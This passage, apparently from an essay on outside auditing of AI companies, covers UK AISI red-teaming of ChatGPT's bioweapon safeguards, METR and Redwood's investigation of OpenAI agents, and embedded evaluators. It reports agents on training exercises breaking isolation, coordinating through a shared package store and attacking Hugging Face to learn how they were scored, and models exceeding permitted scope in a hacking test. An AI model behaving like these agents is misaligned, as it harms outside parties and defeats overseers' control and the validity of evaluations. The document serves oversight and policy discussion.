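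UK AISI had much deeper access. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of the usual refusals, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts and switched off individual protections, which let the testers see whether the next protection would have caught an attack.

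UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product's software, changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining its filters. UK AISI then attacked the new version, and the two teams repeated the process, meeting about once a week. By the end, a tester needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on all kinds of biological request, and set off so many warnings while developing it that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. UK AISI's testers could check whether a repair worked and report back if it didn't, whereas Nasr and colleagues could only suspect that OpenAI had blocked their request without fixing the cause. OpenAI gives no repair times for these flaws, so they can't be compared with CAISI's two.

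Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's privileges, so attackers might never have found them. Rescorla's objection to reporting such flaws hardly applies here, because UK AISI reported privately and OpenAI's users didn't have to install anything. Even a small chance of rediscovery therefore justifies the repair, as long as it doesn't take too much work.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

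The institutes were testing products that customers used or would soon use. In July 2026, a more serious failure happened inside OpenAI, where no customer could have seen it. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from one another began leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored.

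On 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

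The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out experiments such as giving the same agents solvable exercises to see whether they still looked for ways to cheat.

The three visits give some idea of how much difference extra access makes. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how many agents on the message board took no part. For the final visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the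 agents' project. They learned only on the last visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They say both return visits, which OpenAI didn't have to offer, substantially deepened their understanding.

By then the investigators had more material than they could read. A transcript of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, contains roughly 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one full-time reader more than 30 years, and many were longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them,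 but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

It is hard to identify anything that OpenAI repaired because of the investigators' work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the assessment with informing the company's own analysis. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for possible routes of attack and to sort nearly all security alerts before people see them. But the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, and not to investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had argued just before the investigation that the role of training was one of the central questions after such an incident. The agents' transcripts could show what they had done and some of their reasoning,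 but a lasting repair may depend on knowing how training led them to do it.

### Who sets the terms

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and broke further into the company's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

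An auditor usually hopes to be invited back, which is a subtler influence. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders. They acknowledge that this concern affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000.

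METR has nevertheless publicly criticized a company that gives it access. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR concluded that another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and provided little information about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

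METR's staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October, METR reported that its staff and a colleague from Redwood had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week test at OpenAI. Outsiders could not have found such flaws through queries, because these systems monitor internal work. An outside auditor can suggest a patch, as the researcher who studied Parcel did, but cannot install it or offer users a corrected version the way Perplexity did with R1.

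When a producer controls both access and publication, outsiders who know how its system works may not be free to speak about it, as with the radio manufacturers that had TETRA's secret algorithms. The right to publish matters at least as much to an AI auditor as a further level of access.

### Theft, misuse and privacy

Producers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, and one is that auditors can be attacked. In early May 2026 attackers began probing METR's publicly accessible systems for internal data. METR (2026) writes that they seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models, and it believes they got nothing sensitive. But an organisation that works inside several AI companies is an attractive target, and it has far less money for defence than those companies do.

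Even partial access can reveal a model's secrets. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's last layer partly from information about its output probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of showing such probabilities to evaluators. They also point out that a dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Honest evaluators can also lose control of a test. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope during a routine test of their hacking abilities. Giving evaluators company records may also expose customers' conversations.

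The seriousness of these dangers varies with the kind of access. A producer can't recall stolen weights, just as DeepSeek can't recall R1, and a thief could retrain them to remove the safeguards. Leaked results of an internal test would be embarrassing, and might help a competitor or show an attacker where to look, but nobody could run a model from them. Fear of theft is therefore a much better reason to keep the weights on the company's machines than to withhold test results from an auditor.

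Casper and colleagues propose ways to let auditors study weights without taking a copy. A producer could offer a remote service that runs an auditor's calculations on the real model and returns only the results. The auditor could develop the tests on a mock model first. Some results would still let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so they would need a way to settle disputes about particular requests. Alternatively, the producer could bring auditors into a secure room on its premises, as OpenAI in effect did with Wijk and colleagues. There are precedents in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, and US law restricts financial auditors' conflicts of interest.

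Charnock and colleagues add more routine precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where a company and an auditor can combine their material without showing it to each other. Enclaves aren't yet practical for routine work on the largest models, and existing versions require everyone to be online at the same time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence research institute RUSI, recommends that security concerns not delay safety-critical evaluations.

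Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's employees may be a bigger risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. This argument is a fair reply to a company that trusts hundreds of engineers but refuses to admit a few outside auditors. It is less convincing if auditors take sensitive material back to their own offices, where the company can't protect it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

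In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators.

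| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may dispute in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 |

METR is at level 3. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation concerned with biological threats, is at level 1 and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. METR's terms are clearly better than those of the OpenAI investigation. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. METR can also tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction. Anthropic had apparently wanted more control. Days before the announcement, Reuters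 reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought a large say over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. But it had been reviewing such reports since 2025, so the two reviews are weak evidence of what the new arrangement adds. A better test will be whether METR's staff find flaws that Anthropic's own teams have missed, and how long Anthropic then takes to fix them.

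Financial conflicts of interest complicate the choice of evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits avoid this conflict if they bring their own funding, as Anthropic has discussed with some of them, but few have enough money.

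OpenAI was slower. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would hamper an audit even if the contracts gave auditors full access, because they rely on employees to explain the records and point out which ones matter.

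All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord on external auditors that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes" as the standard, but doesn't define any of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that query access with minimal information currently counts as best practice, and partial access to the internals as the state of the art. They reserve full access to weights and records for the "more innovative" standard, and would use it mainly for models with much greater abilities or where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. On their reading, a company making a small update to an existing model could meet the Code's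 standard without giving an auditor any access to the model's internals.
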